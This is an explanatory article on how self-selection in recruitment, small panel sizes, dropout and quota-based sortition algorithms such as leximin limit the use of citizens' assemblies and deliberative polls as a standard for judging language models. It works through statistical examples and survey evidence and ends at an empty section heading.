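# How selection, small samples and dropout limit mini-publics as a standard for judging language models

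## What mini-publics are and how they are used to judge language models

A mini-public is a group of ordinary citizens whom organisers pick by lottery to learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment on it. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who introduced it in 1970 and by 1989 imagined perhaps a thousand citizens deliberating on one issue for perhaps a year. Most real mini-publics are smaller and shorter. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 716 that public authorities convened in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants in total. Organisers in Germany launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026) on a German website about citizens' assemblies.

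Governments commission mini-publics for advice, and researchers have recently begun to use the results as a standard for judging language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how people's opinions changed after a conversation with a chatbot to how opinions had changed in four earlier American mini-publics on the same proposals. A simpler method would compare a model's own answer to a question with a panel's vote on it. Other work puts models in the role of the citizens. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) prompts a model to rate a list of considerations and rank some policy options, then gives it the transcript of a discussion and prompts it to update its answers.

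When a human panel's result is the standard, any error in that result affects the model's score. An unusual panel can make a model look right or wrong.

### From the invitation to the verdict

Recruitment usually runs in two stages. Organisers first write to a large number of people drawn at random from a list such as the electoral roll. Česnulaitytė puts the typical mailing at 10,000 to 20,000 letters in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD study. The people who reply that they are willing to take part form the pool. Organisers then hold a second lottery among them to fill the panel, the group that will meet. Choosing the members of a body by lot is called sortition.

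The second lottery usually has to correct for differences in who accepts the invitation. University graduates, for example, tend to accept more often than other people, so the pool contains too many of them. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to set quotas that limit how few and how many panel members may come from a given group. A panel of 40 might have to contain between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other characteristics relevant to the topic.

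The panel then reads briefing material, hears experts who disagree with one another and puts questions to them. Most discussion happens in small groups. *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) recommends tables of seven or eight people, each with a trained facilitator who gives everyone a chance to speak. Members of the early assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands thought they had learned the most in small groups.

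The two best-known formats are much alike up to this point, but they end differently. A citizens' assembly meets over several days, often on weekends spread across months, and its members finish by voting on joint recommendations, most commonly by majority. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, normally takes a single weekend, and its members do not have to agree on anything. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the event, and the organisers publish the averages or percentages from each round and the change between them.

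*Forms of Mini-Publics*, by Escobar and Elstub, uses "verdict" for the recommendation of a citizens' jury, which is similar to an assembly but smaller. The word also suits any panel's final result on one question, whether a majority decision, a share in favour or an average rating.

Poll results are easier to use for testing a model than an assembly's recommendations. A poll's questions exist before the panel meets, so a researcher can put them word for word to a model or to a second group of people. Assembly members often write the options themselves. Spada and Peixoto point out that this makes it hard to combine the results of several panels, since each will have voted on different texts. The same problem makes it hard to compare an assembly with a model.

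### Why prefer a considered judgment

An ordinary survey is cheaper than a mini-public and can easily reach more people. The case against using it as the standard is that many respondents have hardly thought about the question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* cites what social scientists call rational ignorance, meaning that people have little reason to spend time and effort learning about public issues. *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll* (Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting answers as "top of the head" reactions to headlines. A model that gave well-informed answers would score badly against such a survey wherever the public was poorly informed.

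Answers can also change a lot once people have studied a topic. In a South Korean poll in 2011, the share who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, and support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. In London in 2010, 89% of participants favoured full disclosure of politicians' and officials' contacts with lobbyists at the start, and 59% did at the end. The lab picked these results for its own website, so they are probably larger than the typical shift. They don't prove that the later opinions are better, but they do show that the choice of standard matters. A model that matched the Londoners' first answers on lobbying would miss their final answers by 30 points.

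Hewitt and colleagues add a reason that is more about politics than knowledge. People who disagree about which way a chatbot should influence opinion on taxes might still agree that balanced briefings and discussion with people of other views are a fair way to change someone's mind. They argue that participants in a deliberative poll change their views mostly because they recognise reasons they endorse. They concede that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing material, and that no such choice is free of bias. They also left some questions, including those on immigration, out of their benchmark because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

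### How many people take part

Spada and Peixoto report that the median mini-public in the 2023 edition of the OECD's database has 40 participants. Three quarters of the cases have fewer than 78, and only six have more than 800. Flanigan and colleagues analysed ten real panels from six organisations in Europe and North America, which had a similar median of 37.5 members and ranged from 20 to 170.

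The formats differ a good deal in size. Česnulaitytė's averages come from an earlier edition of the same database:

| Format | Average members per panel | Average days of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 |
| Planning cell (a German format, often with several groups in parallel) | 24 | 3.2 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 |

The figure for assemblies comes from only six cases. Česnulaitytė also counted five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries because their design resembled a jury's, so a body called an assembly may not have a large panel. Deliberative polls ranged from 62 to 669 members.

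Polls about AI itself have reported larger totals, but these combine participants from several countries. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report 1,545 participants in the 2023 forum on chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. They came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and the American part, which Hewitt and colleagues later used, had 393. About 900 people joined the 2024 forum, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the polling lab, the organisers recruited each country's groups independently. The forum therefore amounts to five separate deliberations, with an average of about 180 people each, and only the Nigerian panel can show what Nigerians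 concluded.

### Whose judgment a verdict estimates

Suppose a panel ends with 58% in favour of a proposal. That figure can be used to estimate the judgment of several different groups, and how much error it contains depends on which group the user means. This group is called the verdict's target.

The least ambitious use of a panel's vote is to describe the panel itself. If every member votes, the 58% has no sampling error. A researcher can then say whether a model agreed with these particular people, but can't extend the result to anyone else. For some mini-publics, this may be the only fair reading. Escobar and Elstub note that organisers intend the smaller ones to be demographically diverse, not statistically representative.

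A second possible target is the public's present opinion. A mini-public measures this poorly because it is designed to give its members information and arguments that the public has not had. In a deliberative poll, only the questionnaire that members answer before the event can estimate present opinion.

Most users of mini-publics want to know what the public would think if everyone had gone through the same deliberation. *Considered Opinions*, an account of deliberative polling in Britain, distinguishes an ordinary poll, which is meant to show what people think, from a deliberative poll, which is meant to show what they would think with more information and more serious thought. The Stanford lab goes further and describes the changes it measures as "the conclusions the public would reach". No country has put its whole population through a weekend of briefings and small-group discussion,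 so a panel's result can't be checked against a true value the way a pre-election survey can be checked against the election. People can only judge the estimate by how the panel was assembled and how it deliberated.

Spada and Peixoto distinguish between input and output representativeness. Input representativeness is how well the members' opinions before the event match those of the population. Output representativeness is how closely the final decision matches what the population would decide after a similar process. Organisers can check input representativeness, at least roughly, by comparing the members' initial answers with a good survey, but output representativeness is an ideal benchmark.

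The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even a perfectly representative sample does not help, because once participants have changed their minds, their decision no longer represents what the population prefers. Defenders such as Fishkin reply that they never meant mini-publics to capture the public's raw preferences. Both seem to be right, but about different targets. Lafont's objection refutes any claim that a verdict is the public's present opinion. The third target remains a valid goal, though it is still unclear how close a single panel comes to it.

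Unlike survey respondents, who answer separately, panel members talk to each other, so a persuasive speaker or a weak expert session can push many of them in the same direction, however well they match the population. Spada and Peixoto therefore treat a whole mini-public as a single group in an experiment, with a result somewhat above or below the ideal one for reasons peculiar to that group. Adding members does not remove this deviation. Averaging the results of several identical panels would reduce it, but Spada and Peixoto knew of no case in which organisers had done so with panels from one large representative sample. The 2024 Meta forum is not such a case, as its five deliberations took place in five different countries.

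### Sampling error and bias

Spada and Peixoto give an example of how a small sample affects an estimate. Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy, and someone asks 40 people picked purely at random. The expected number of supporters is 24, but the actual number will usually differ by chance, which is called sampling error. In about 95 of 100 such samples, the share of supporters will fall between 45% and 75%. In roughly one sample in eight, supporters will not form a majority.

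In practice the organisers have only one sample and do not know the true share, so they estimate it from the sample. If 24 of their 40 people support the policy, they report 60% with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 75%. The 95% means that if they repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. A larger sample gives a narrower interval.

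Bias is an error that does not average out. Suppose support in the population is still 60%, but 6% of supporters accept an invitation to a mini-public and only 3% of opponents do (these rates are invented). If 10,000 people receive a letter, 360 supporters and 120 opponents join the pool, so support in the pool is 75%. Random panels from this pool will scatter around 75%, and panels of 40 will scatter widely. A panel of 4,000, drawn from a much larger mailing with the same acceptance rates, would nearly always land within about 1.3 points of 75%. Its narrow confidence interval would exclude the true 60%, so it would look far more trustworthy than a panel of 40 despite being just as wrong on average.

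### What gets lost between the population and the verdict

A hypothetical city asks a citizens' assembly to consider a traffic charge. It takes names from official registers, which can miss immigrants, homeless people and others. The city writes to 10,000 people and 400 agree to take part. The other 9,600 may well think differently about traffic, or about spending weekends discussing it. A lottery with quotas for age, sex and education then fills 50 seats from the 400 volunteers. The quotas can correct imbalances that the city has measured, but they don't directly correct others, such as a shortage of people who dislike public meetings. With only 50 seats, the assembly can also differ a lot from the city's population by chance.

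Six members drop out before the final vote. Farrell and colleagues warn that dropout can be related to people's demographic group, ideology or psychological disposition, so the six may not be a random subset of the members. The 44 members who stay to the end, called completers, have spent several weekends influencing one another, and some have talked much more than others. Of the 44, 25 (57%) vote for the charge.

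Even if those 44 people were a random sample who had never met, the 95% confidence interval around the 57% would run from about 42% to 71%. A researcher may later compare a language model's answer with the 57%, but can't tell from that figure which of the earlier steps went wrong.

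## Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to a mini-public never join the pool of volunteers. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report that people who run the lotteries told them 2% to 5% of invitees are willing to take part. Spada and Peixoto found 343 cases in the OECD's database with a usable acceptance rate, and the median was 4%. Nine in ten of these cases had a rate below 11%, and only four cases had a rate above 40%. About half of all entries in the database give no rate. Organisers may be less willing to publish a low rate, so the true median could be lower.

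Organisers plan for low acceptance rates. The Citizens' Assembly for Democracy's *How sortition works* describes the arithmetic for a national assembly in Germany. The organisers wanted 160 members and assumed that 3% of the people they wrote to would accept, so they set out to draw 5,333 addresses from local population registers. They had picked a low rate on purpose, to have volunteers to spare. But some municipalities sent no data and only 4,362 people received an invitation, so at least 3.7% of them had to accept to fill the seats.

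### What counts as accepting

Published rates range much more widely than these figures suggest. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collected the following from earlier studies:

| Mini-public | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks | 1% |
| Citizens' assembly, Ontario | 5.7% |
| Citizens' assembly, Netherlands | 6.2% |
| Citizens' assembly, British Columbia | 7.4% |
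| Deliberative polls, typical figure | about 20% |
| Citizens' juries in Britain, average | 20% |
| Eleven local citizens' juries in Spain, average | 29.7% |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 30% |

Jacquet warns that acceptance rates are hardly comparable. Some organisers divide by the number of letters they sent, others by the number of people they reached on the phone or the number who answered a first survey. Acceptances may include everyone who said yes, or only those who turned up. For the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, held in Britain in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people. Spada and Peixoto report that 2,742 of them were interested in principle and 1,155 then agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%. Jacquet's own rate of 3.0% for a Belgian climate panel counts the 75 of 2,500 people who volunteered, but only 45 people deliberated, which is 1.8%.

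The participation rate of the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots is even harder to compare with the others. Chang and colleagues report a rate of 9.4%, or 1,545 of the 16,344 people who answered a first survey. This understates how many were willing, because the organisers assigned 1,502 interested people to a control group without inviting them. A third of the respondents were interested and 39% of those invited took part, so the rate would have been about 13% if everyone interested had been invited. On the other hand, all 16,344 had already signed up with a polling company to answer surveys, and letters to random households would have recruited a much smaller share.

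### Why people decline

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian mini-publics. The G1000 brought 704 people together for a day in 2011 to discuss social security, immigration and the distribution of wealth. The G100 met for a weekend in a municipality south of Brussels. The Climate Citizens Parliament, which a provincial government organised, took three weekends in 2015. All three had an acceptance rate of about 3%, although the G1000's recruiters phoned hesitant people back to persuade them. Only three of the G100's 47 participants came through the random phone calls, and the rest heard of it from friends, family or advertisements. The organisers covered travel and meals and arranged childcare, but did not promise pay.

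Jacquet sorts the explanations into six kinds, three of which came up more than ten times. Many people put their private life first. A mother of three kept weekends for her family, and a 25-year-old man preferred to spend the time on his business. Others had a clash on the day, such as a wedding or a relative in hospital. Some were sorry to miss the event, while others admitted they were glad of the excuse. The third common explanation was doubt that the mini-public would have any influence. People who gave this reason wanted some sign that the message would reach people outside the room, though none of them demanded a binding vote.

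The other three reasons came up less often. Some interviewees did not feel competent. One construction worker would have given his opinion on a new roundabout but not on the social security system. Some disliked meetings. A retired man remembered how the audience at a local meeting had mocked him for saying something "stupid", and a woman who often signed petitions online was afraid of how strangers would look at her. A few people rejected politics altogether. They thought politicians used consultations to manipulate the public, and it made no difference to them that citizens had set up the G1000 and the G100.

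Refusals distort the pool only if the reasons for them are related to people's opinions on the question. A wedding is as likely to keep away a supporter of a carbon tax as an opponent. But people who decline because they distrust politicians probably also think differently about giving the government more money or power. The same pool can therefore represent opinion well on one question and poorly on another. For example, the absence of shy people may make little difference to a panel's answer on pensions, but it could easily affect the answer on whether chatbots should offer companionship.

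Jacquet chose his interviewees for variety, so his counts do not show how common each reason is among all who decline. Of the people he approached, 57% agreed to an interview, a far higher share than had agreed to take part in the mini-publics. The other 43% refused both the mini-public and the interview, and the most alienated people are probably among them.

### How members differ from everyone else

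Earlier studies that Jacquet reviews found that participants are older, better educated and more often male than the population, though the gaps are smaller than in most other political activities. Participants are also more interested in politics and more confident that they can influence it. A forum in Louisiana attracted people who were more moderate than average and who valued discussion. Such people may well change their minds more readily than others. If so, the forum would overstate how much discussion would change the public's views.

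Personality is harder to compare because few surveys of the population measure it. *Representative Personalities?*, by Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, makes the comparison for nine one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic, which Austria held in 2023, one in each federal state. The national statistics office sent out 14,999 invitations. The researchers measured participants' locus of control at the start of each assembly and put the same questions to a separate sample of Austrians. Locus of control is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. On a five-point scale, the 316 participants averaged 3.95 and the 2,603 survey respondents 3.50, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

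Part of that gap may come from age. The survey targeted people aged 18 to 59, while the assemblies admitted people up to 89, and the oldest participants scored about a quarter of a point above the youngest. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap of nearly half a point. The survey respondents were also, in a sense, volunteers, so the difference between participants and all Austrians could be larger than the measured one.

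Bechtold and colleagues cite a study by Jennstål, which found that extraverted people and those open to new experiences are more willing to join. They could not confirm this in Austria. Their personality table compares only people who responded to different versions of the invitation letter, so it can't show whether participants as a whole were more extraverted than the public.

The most direct evidence on prior views comes from France. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* compared how the convention's members and the general public answered identical questions. The members were broadly representative, but at the start they favoured climate policies somewhat more than the public did, as one would expect if people who care about a topic are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. *Raw Data from the Observation of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*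 notes that a lottery selects volunteers, whose motives and free time may be unusual. Organisers therefore need to measure the resulting bias even when the members match the population in age, sex and education, as the French members roughly did.

### What the Meta forum's control group can show

Chang and colleagues conclude that the participants in the 2023 Meta forum were highly representative of their four countries and that the results apply to the general population. They base this partly on a comparison with 1,108 people who answered the same questionnaires but did not deliberate.

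The polling company YouGov first surveyed members of its opt-in panels, which people sign up for on their own initiative, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The survey asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions, and 5,476 said yes. The organisers assigned 3,974 of them to the forum and the other 1,502 to the control group. The controls had therefore volunteered twice, once for YouGov's panel and once for the discussions, just like the participants. Anything that all volunteers have in common will be present in both groups and cancel out when they are compared.

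The participants and the control group were close in gender and age, but YouGov had weighted each group separately to match the population on age, gender and education. Such weighting can hide imbalances in who took part. In Brazil, 8% of the participants had no more than primary schooling, but the figure is 22% in the weighted comparison with the control group. Some differences in education remained even after weighting. In Brazil, the share of people whose education had ended with secondary school was 12 points lower among participants than among controls. In Spain, the share who had been to university was 12 or 14 points higher among participants, depending on which of the report's figures one uses.

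The attitudes are more informative. Before the forum, both groups rated 36 proposals from 0 to 10. Even if the groups were identical, about two of the 36 ratings would differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The report finds one significant difference in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil, which is about what chance would produce, but 13 in Germany.

The German participants were generally more cautious than the controls. On average, they rated letting informed users do what they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships, at 3.77, while the controls rated it at 4.83. On whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations, the averages were 4.04 and 4.98. Chang and colleagues describe these differences as small, and both groups were on the same side of the midpoint. But everyone in both groups had already said they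 were interested. Giving up a weekend is a bigger request than filling in a second questionnaire, and 40% of the invited Germans took part, while 81% of the controls completed their questionnaire. The comparison seems to have picked up self-selection at that last step, but it cannot detect any at the two earlier steps.

Prior use of chatbots shows how much self-selection could bias the results. Between 60% and 64% of the participants in each country had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum, which took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Among the Americans, users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to unrestricted use of chatbots. If only 30% of American adults had used one at the time (an invented figure), users would be over-represented in the sample by about 30 points. With a 25-point gap between users and non-users, that would raise support in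 the sample by 7.5 points. A control group with the same share of users would have the same bias, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

The 10,868 people who answered the first survey and were not interested would be a better comparison group if they had also rated the proposals. Even that comparison would not show how people who sign up for online panels differ from those who don't.

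### From a small correlation to a large bias

A formula set out by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in 2018 gives the exact amount by which self-selection shifts the average opinion of a pool. Meng wrote it for large data sets that are not random samples, but it applies to mini-publics with little change.

We can assign every person in the population two numbers. The first is their opinion, for example 1 if they support a proposal and 0 if they don't. The second is 1 if they would join the pool when invited and 0 if they wouldn't. The average of the second number is the acceptance rate, *f*.

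The covariance of the two numbers, which measures how far they go up and down together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Only people who would join contribute to the average of the product, so it equals *f* times the average opinion among joiners. The covariance is therefore:

*f* × (average opinion of joiners − average opinion of everyone)

The expression in brackets is the bias of the pool, so the bias equals the covariance divided by *f*. A covariance is also the correlation between the two numbers, ρ, times their two standard deviations. For opinion, call the standard deviation σ. For a number that is 1 with frequency *f* and otherwise 0, it is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives:

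bias = ρ × σ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*)

If the acceptance rate is 3%, the correlation is 0.02, and the population is evenly split (σ = 0.5), the bias is 0.02 × 0.5 × √(0.97/0.03) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Support in the pool would then average 55.7%, compared with 50% in the population. Scored against this pool, a language model that reproduced the public's opinion perfectly would appear to be off by nearly six points, while a model with the same lean as the volunteers would appear to have no error.

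A correlation of 0.02 is tiny by the standards of social science. In this example it means that 3.34% of supporters and 2.66% of opponents accept the invitation. Out of 10,000 letters, 167 supporters and 133 opponents would accept. The invented case in the previous section, where 6% of supporters and 3% of opponents accepted and the pool was 15 points off, has a correlation of only 0.07.

Sending more letters does not help here either, because the number of letters is not in the formula. *f* is the share of people who would accept an invitation, not the share of the country that receives one. However large the pool gets, its average will be no closer to the truth than the average of a simple random sample of 77 people typically is.

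The acceptance rate, by contrast, matters a lot. These are the biases for an evenly split population, in percentage points:

| Acceptance rate | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 24.9 |
| 3% | 5.7 | 14.2 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.8 |

Nobody can observe the correlation between opinion and joining for a real question, because the people who declined have not given their opinions. The Austrian data allow a rough guess at its size. If 3% of Austrians would have joined, the gap in locus of control between participants and survey respondents implies a correlation of about 0.11 between that trait and joining. Suppose that locus of control also has a correlation of 0.2 with opinion on some policy, and that nothing else connects that opinion with joining. The correlation between opinion and joining is then 0.11 × 0.2, or about 0.02. The example above is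 therefore plausible, since a single trait that recruiters rarely look at would be enough to produce it. Other traits could add to the bias or offset it.

### Getting more people to accept

One remedy is to make the invitation more attractive. Bechtold and colleagues tested this by sending each of the 14,999 Austrians one of three versions of the letter, chosen at random. The standard version asked for people's ideas and solutions. The second asked about their experiences, and the third stressed that different personal perspectives count, including those of people who are seldom heard.

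The letter about perspectives raised acceptance by about 17% relative to the standard letter, which would turn a rate of 4% into about 4.7%. The letter about experiences made no clear difference. People who answered the letter about perspectives also scored between 0.13 and 0.18 points lower on locus of control than those who answered the standard one. This narrowed the gap with the general population, but most of it remained.

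The letter about perspectives probably did less to close the education gap. Across all three letters, the odds of accepting were more than twice as high for people with the Matura, the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university, as for people without it. Bechtold and colleagues report that the letter about perspectives deterred people without the Matura. But their table for this result has no separate term for education, so the estimate seems to mix the letter's effect with this group's general reluctance to accept. In either case, there is no sign that the letter closed the gap.

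Payment might raise acceptance more than rewording the invitation does. Deliberative polls usually pay participants, and Jacquet asks whether money could outweigh some reasons for declining but leaves the question open. Bechtold and colleagues cite an American study by Neblo and others that offered people substantial payments or a discussion with a member of Congress. They put the study's effects at around 14%, about as much as they got from rewording a letter. Spada and Peixoto call for dedicated research on incentives, since it is unclear how far payment can raise acceptance or whether it would introduce its own biases.

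That second worry matters because, in the formula, a higher acceptance rate reduces the bias only if the correlation does not rise too much. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the population supports higher welfare benefits and that 3% of both supporters and opponents accept an unpaid invitation, so the pool has no bias. Paying participants then attracts people who are short of money, and acceptance rises to 8% among supporters and 4% among opponents. The overall rate doubles to 6%, but support in the pool rises from 50% to 67%. An organiser who looked only at the acceptance rate would think recruitment had improved.

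Some practitioners expect more people to accept once mini-publics become a permanent part of government. The evidence so far is mixed. Spada and Peixoto found acceptance rates of 10% and 7.5% for two assemblies in Ireland and 3% for one in Belgium, although both countries have a lot of experience with mini-publics. Georgia and the Italian city of Bologna, which had almost no experience with them, had rates of 44% and 17.5%. Making participation mandatory would not completely solve the problem either. Jury service is mandatory in the United States, but juries there still tend to be whiter, older and better educated than the population.

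### What the pool alone can establish

If 3% of the people invited join a pool and 60% of that pool agree with a proposal, support in the population could lie anywhere from 1.8% to 98.8%, unless we make some assumption about the people who declined. The 3% who would join contribute 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 percentage points to overall support. The other 97% contribute nothing if they all disagree and 97 points if they all agree. This range does not yet allow for chance. Economists call its limits worst-case bounds and usually credit Charles Manski with them. The range is always as wide as the share of people who decline, so even Georgia's 44% acceptance rate would leave it 56 points wide.

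No one believes the truth is near either bound, but the bounds show how much of any narrower conclusion comes from assumptions rather than data.

The strongest assumption is that people who decline think the same on average as people who accept. Under this assumption, the interval becomes a single figure, 60%. Anyone who presents a panel's result as the public's view without further adjustment is relying on this assumption. The evidence from Austria and France makes it hard to defend as a general rule, though it may hold for some questions.

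A weaker assumption is that the volunteers are at least as favourable to the proposal as everyone else. Support in the population is then at most 60%, but the lower end of the interval remains 1.8%. This assumption is credible for a climate panel, given what happened in France. For most topics there is no comparable evidence about which way the volunteers lean.

One can also assume a limit on how much those who declined differ from the pool. If support among them is within 10 points of the pool's 60%, support in the population is between 50.3% and 69.7%, just enough to establish a majority. With a limit of 20 points, the range is 40.6% to 79.4%, and a majority is no longer certain. Whoever sets the limit has to justify it, ideally with differences measured for similar panels. The French comparison is the right kind of evidence, but a similar comparison would be needed for the country and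 topic in question.

Quotas and weights also depend on the assumption that people who accept and people who decline think alike if they share the same age, education and other recorded characteristics. This is easier to believe for some of the reasons for declining that Jacquet reports than for others. Young parents who keep their weekends free for their children may well think like the young parents who attend. People who regard every consultation as manipulation are less likely to think like participants of the same age and education.

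For opinions before deliberation, it is better to ask a good random sample of the population the same questions. People refuse surveys too, but a ten-minute interview puts off fewer of them than three weekends of meetings. If the survey finds 52% support and the pool has 60%, the researcher knows that support is eight points higher in the pool than in the population.

The survey can't show what the people who declined would have thought after deliberating. To estimate that, a researcher could add the panel's change in opinion to the survey's result. If support in the panel rose from 60% to 70%, adding those 10 points to the survey's 52% would give an estimate of 62% for the public. This assumes that the people who stayed away would have shifted as much as those who came, which the Meta forum gives some reason to doubt. Chang and colleagues report that American chatbot users and non-users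 generally moved towards each other during the forum, so people with different experience did not all shift in the same direction. A sample with too many users would then give the wrong average change as well as the wrong starting point. Hewitt and colleagues' benchmark draws on these American data, and self-selection still affects it even though it compares changes in opinion rather than initial answers.

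## What the stratified lottery and weighting correct

The second lottery makes a panel match the population on the characteristics that organisers recorded, but it corrects bias in the panel's opinions only as far as those characteristics explain who volunteered.

### How the draw works

Organisers first record the relevant facts about each volunteer. In Germany, the Citizens' Assembly for Democracy used gender, age group, education, federal state, size of municipality and migrant background. It took some of these from the population registers and others from the reply forms. Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Sortition and its Principles*, compared 29 assemblies held in nine European countries in 2020 and 2021. They used similar characteristics. The core ones were gender, age and place of residence, but education, ethnic group, socio-economic status and attitude to the topic were also common.

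The organisers then turn population shares into quotas. People aged 65 and over made up 24.5% of the German population aged 15 and over, or about 39 of 160 seats. University graduates made up 17.6%, or about 28 seats. A quota usually allows one seat more or fewer, because a panel that meets every target exactly may not exist.

Some quotas are deliberately out of proportion to population. The German organisers distributed seats among the federal states by their votes in the upper house of parliament, so Bremen got 7 seats and North Rhine-Westphalia 14, although North Rhine-Westphalia has more than 25 times as many inhabitants. Three Polish cities gave districts seats in proportion to the square root of their population, then added a few for the smallest districts. There are political reasons for such rules, but anyone estimating national or city-wide opinion from the results has to correct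 for the imbalance.

The next step is to find panels that satisfy all the quotas at once. There are about 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 50 people from a pool of 400, and no known method is guaranteed to find a valid panel quickly in every case. Older programs fill one seat at a time, picking at random among the people who seem unlikely to cause a quota violation later, and start again if they cannot complete a valid panel. Another technique starts with a complete random panel and changes it little by little until it meets the quotas. Poznań and Kraków each produced six panels in this way and rolled a die to choose one.

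Gąsiorowska found that 15 of the 29 assemblies used a newer algorithm designed to make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. In Ireland, France and Scotland, pollsters contacted people from the first random selection and gave a seat to anyone willing who fitted the remaining quotas. That procedure has no lottery among the volunteers, and it favours people who are easy to reach.

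### Why the volunteers' chances differ

Suppose half of the adults in the hypothetical city with the traffic charge are graduates. The city sends 5,000 of its 10,000 letters to graduates and 5,000 to non-graduates. Of the 400 people who volunteer for the 50 seats, 320 are graduates and 80 are not.

If each of the 400 volunteers had the same 12.5% chance of a seat, the 50-person panel would have about 40 graduates. The city wants equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, so it has to draw 25 people from the 320 graduates and 25 from the 80 non-graduates. A graduate then has a 7.8% chance of a seat and a non-graduate 31.3%. No selection algorithm can avoid this fourfold difference, because it follows from the quotas and the make-up of the pool.

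When quotas cover only one characteristic, the obvious fair method is to draw at random within each group, but quotas for six or seven characteristics interact. An older graduate from the city centre may belong to several groups that are all overrepresented in the pool, and a program that fills one seat at a time will then hardly ever choose that person. Flanigan and colleagues (2021) tested the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used until then. In nine of their ten real pools, it gave some volunteers a chance close to zero, even though other lotteries that met the quotas would have given everyone a reasonable chance.

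### Leximin: raising the lowest chances first

Flanigan and colleagues developed a replacement called leximin, which finds the lottery that maximizes the lowest selection chance among volunteers. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one that maximizes the second-lowest chance, and so on.

In an invented example, a panel of two is drawn from seven volunteers, and the quotas require exactly one graduate and exactly one person who is worried about climate change. Four volunteers are worried graduates. The other three are a worried non-graduate, an unworried graduate and an unworried non-graduate. A valid panel pairs either a worried graduate with the unworried non-graduate, or the unworried graduate with the worried non-graduate. A coin toss between these pairings gives each worried graduate a 12.5% chance of selection and the other three people 50% each. Leximin instead uses the first pairing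 in 80% of draws. The unworried non-graduate then has an 80% chance and everyone else has 20%, and no valid lottery can raise the lowest chance above 20%.

Real pools allow far too many panels to list. Flanigan and colleagues start with a small set of valid panels, compute the fairest lottery over that set, and search for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. When no such panel exists, the lottery is provably as fair as possible. The procedure took between one second and 67 minutes on ordinary computers. The table shows five of their ten pools. The figures for the older program are upper limits, which they estimated by running it repeatedly.

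| Organiser | Pool | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older program | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest of five) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

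Leximin gave many volunteers a better chance of selection than the older program had. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the older program than anyone had under leximin.

The final draw can take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the leximin lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, some of them duplicates, numbered 000 to 999. They then drew the three digits with lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7%. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) later studied such lotteries in general.

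Later work has questioned whether leximin has the right goal. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that leximin can be manipulated because it raises low chances without regard for high ones. In the pool of seven, a worried graduate who claimed to be an unworried non-graduate would raise her chance of selection from 20% to 37.5%. The opposite rule, minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible, but it often leaves many people with no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the most random lottery that the quotas permit, which gives the same probability to every panel that meets them, so organisers would have to justify only the quotas.

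These differences matter less to someone using the verdict to estimate public opinion than they do to the volunteers. Any panel that meets the quotas has the right number of graduates, whichever algorithm picked it. In their largest pool, Flanigan and colleagues also found that leximin and the older program were about equally good at representing groups that combine two characteristics, such as young women. Leximin equalises chances among people who have already volunteered, so on any characteristic without a quota it tends to keep the panel close to the pool, including whatever is unusual about the pool.

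### Offsetting each person's chance of joining

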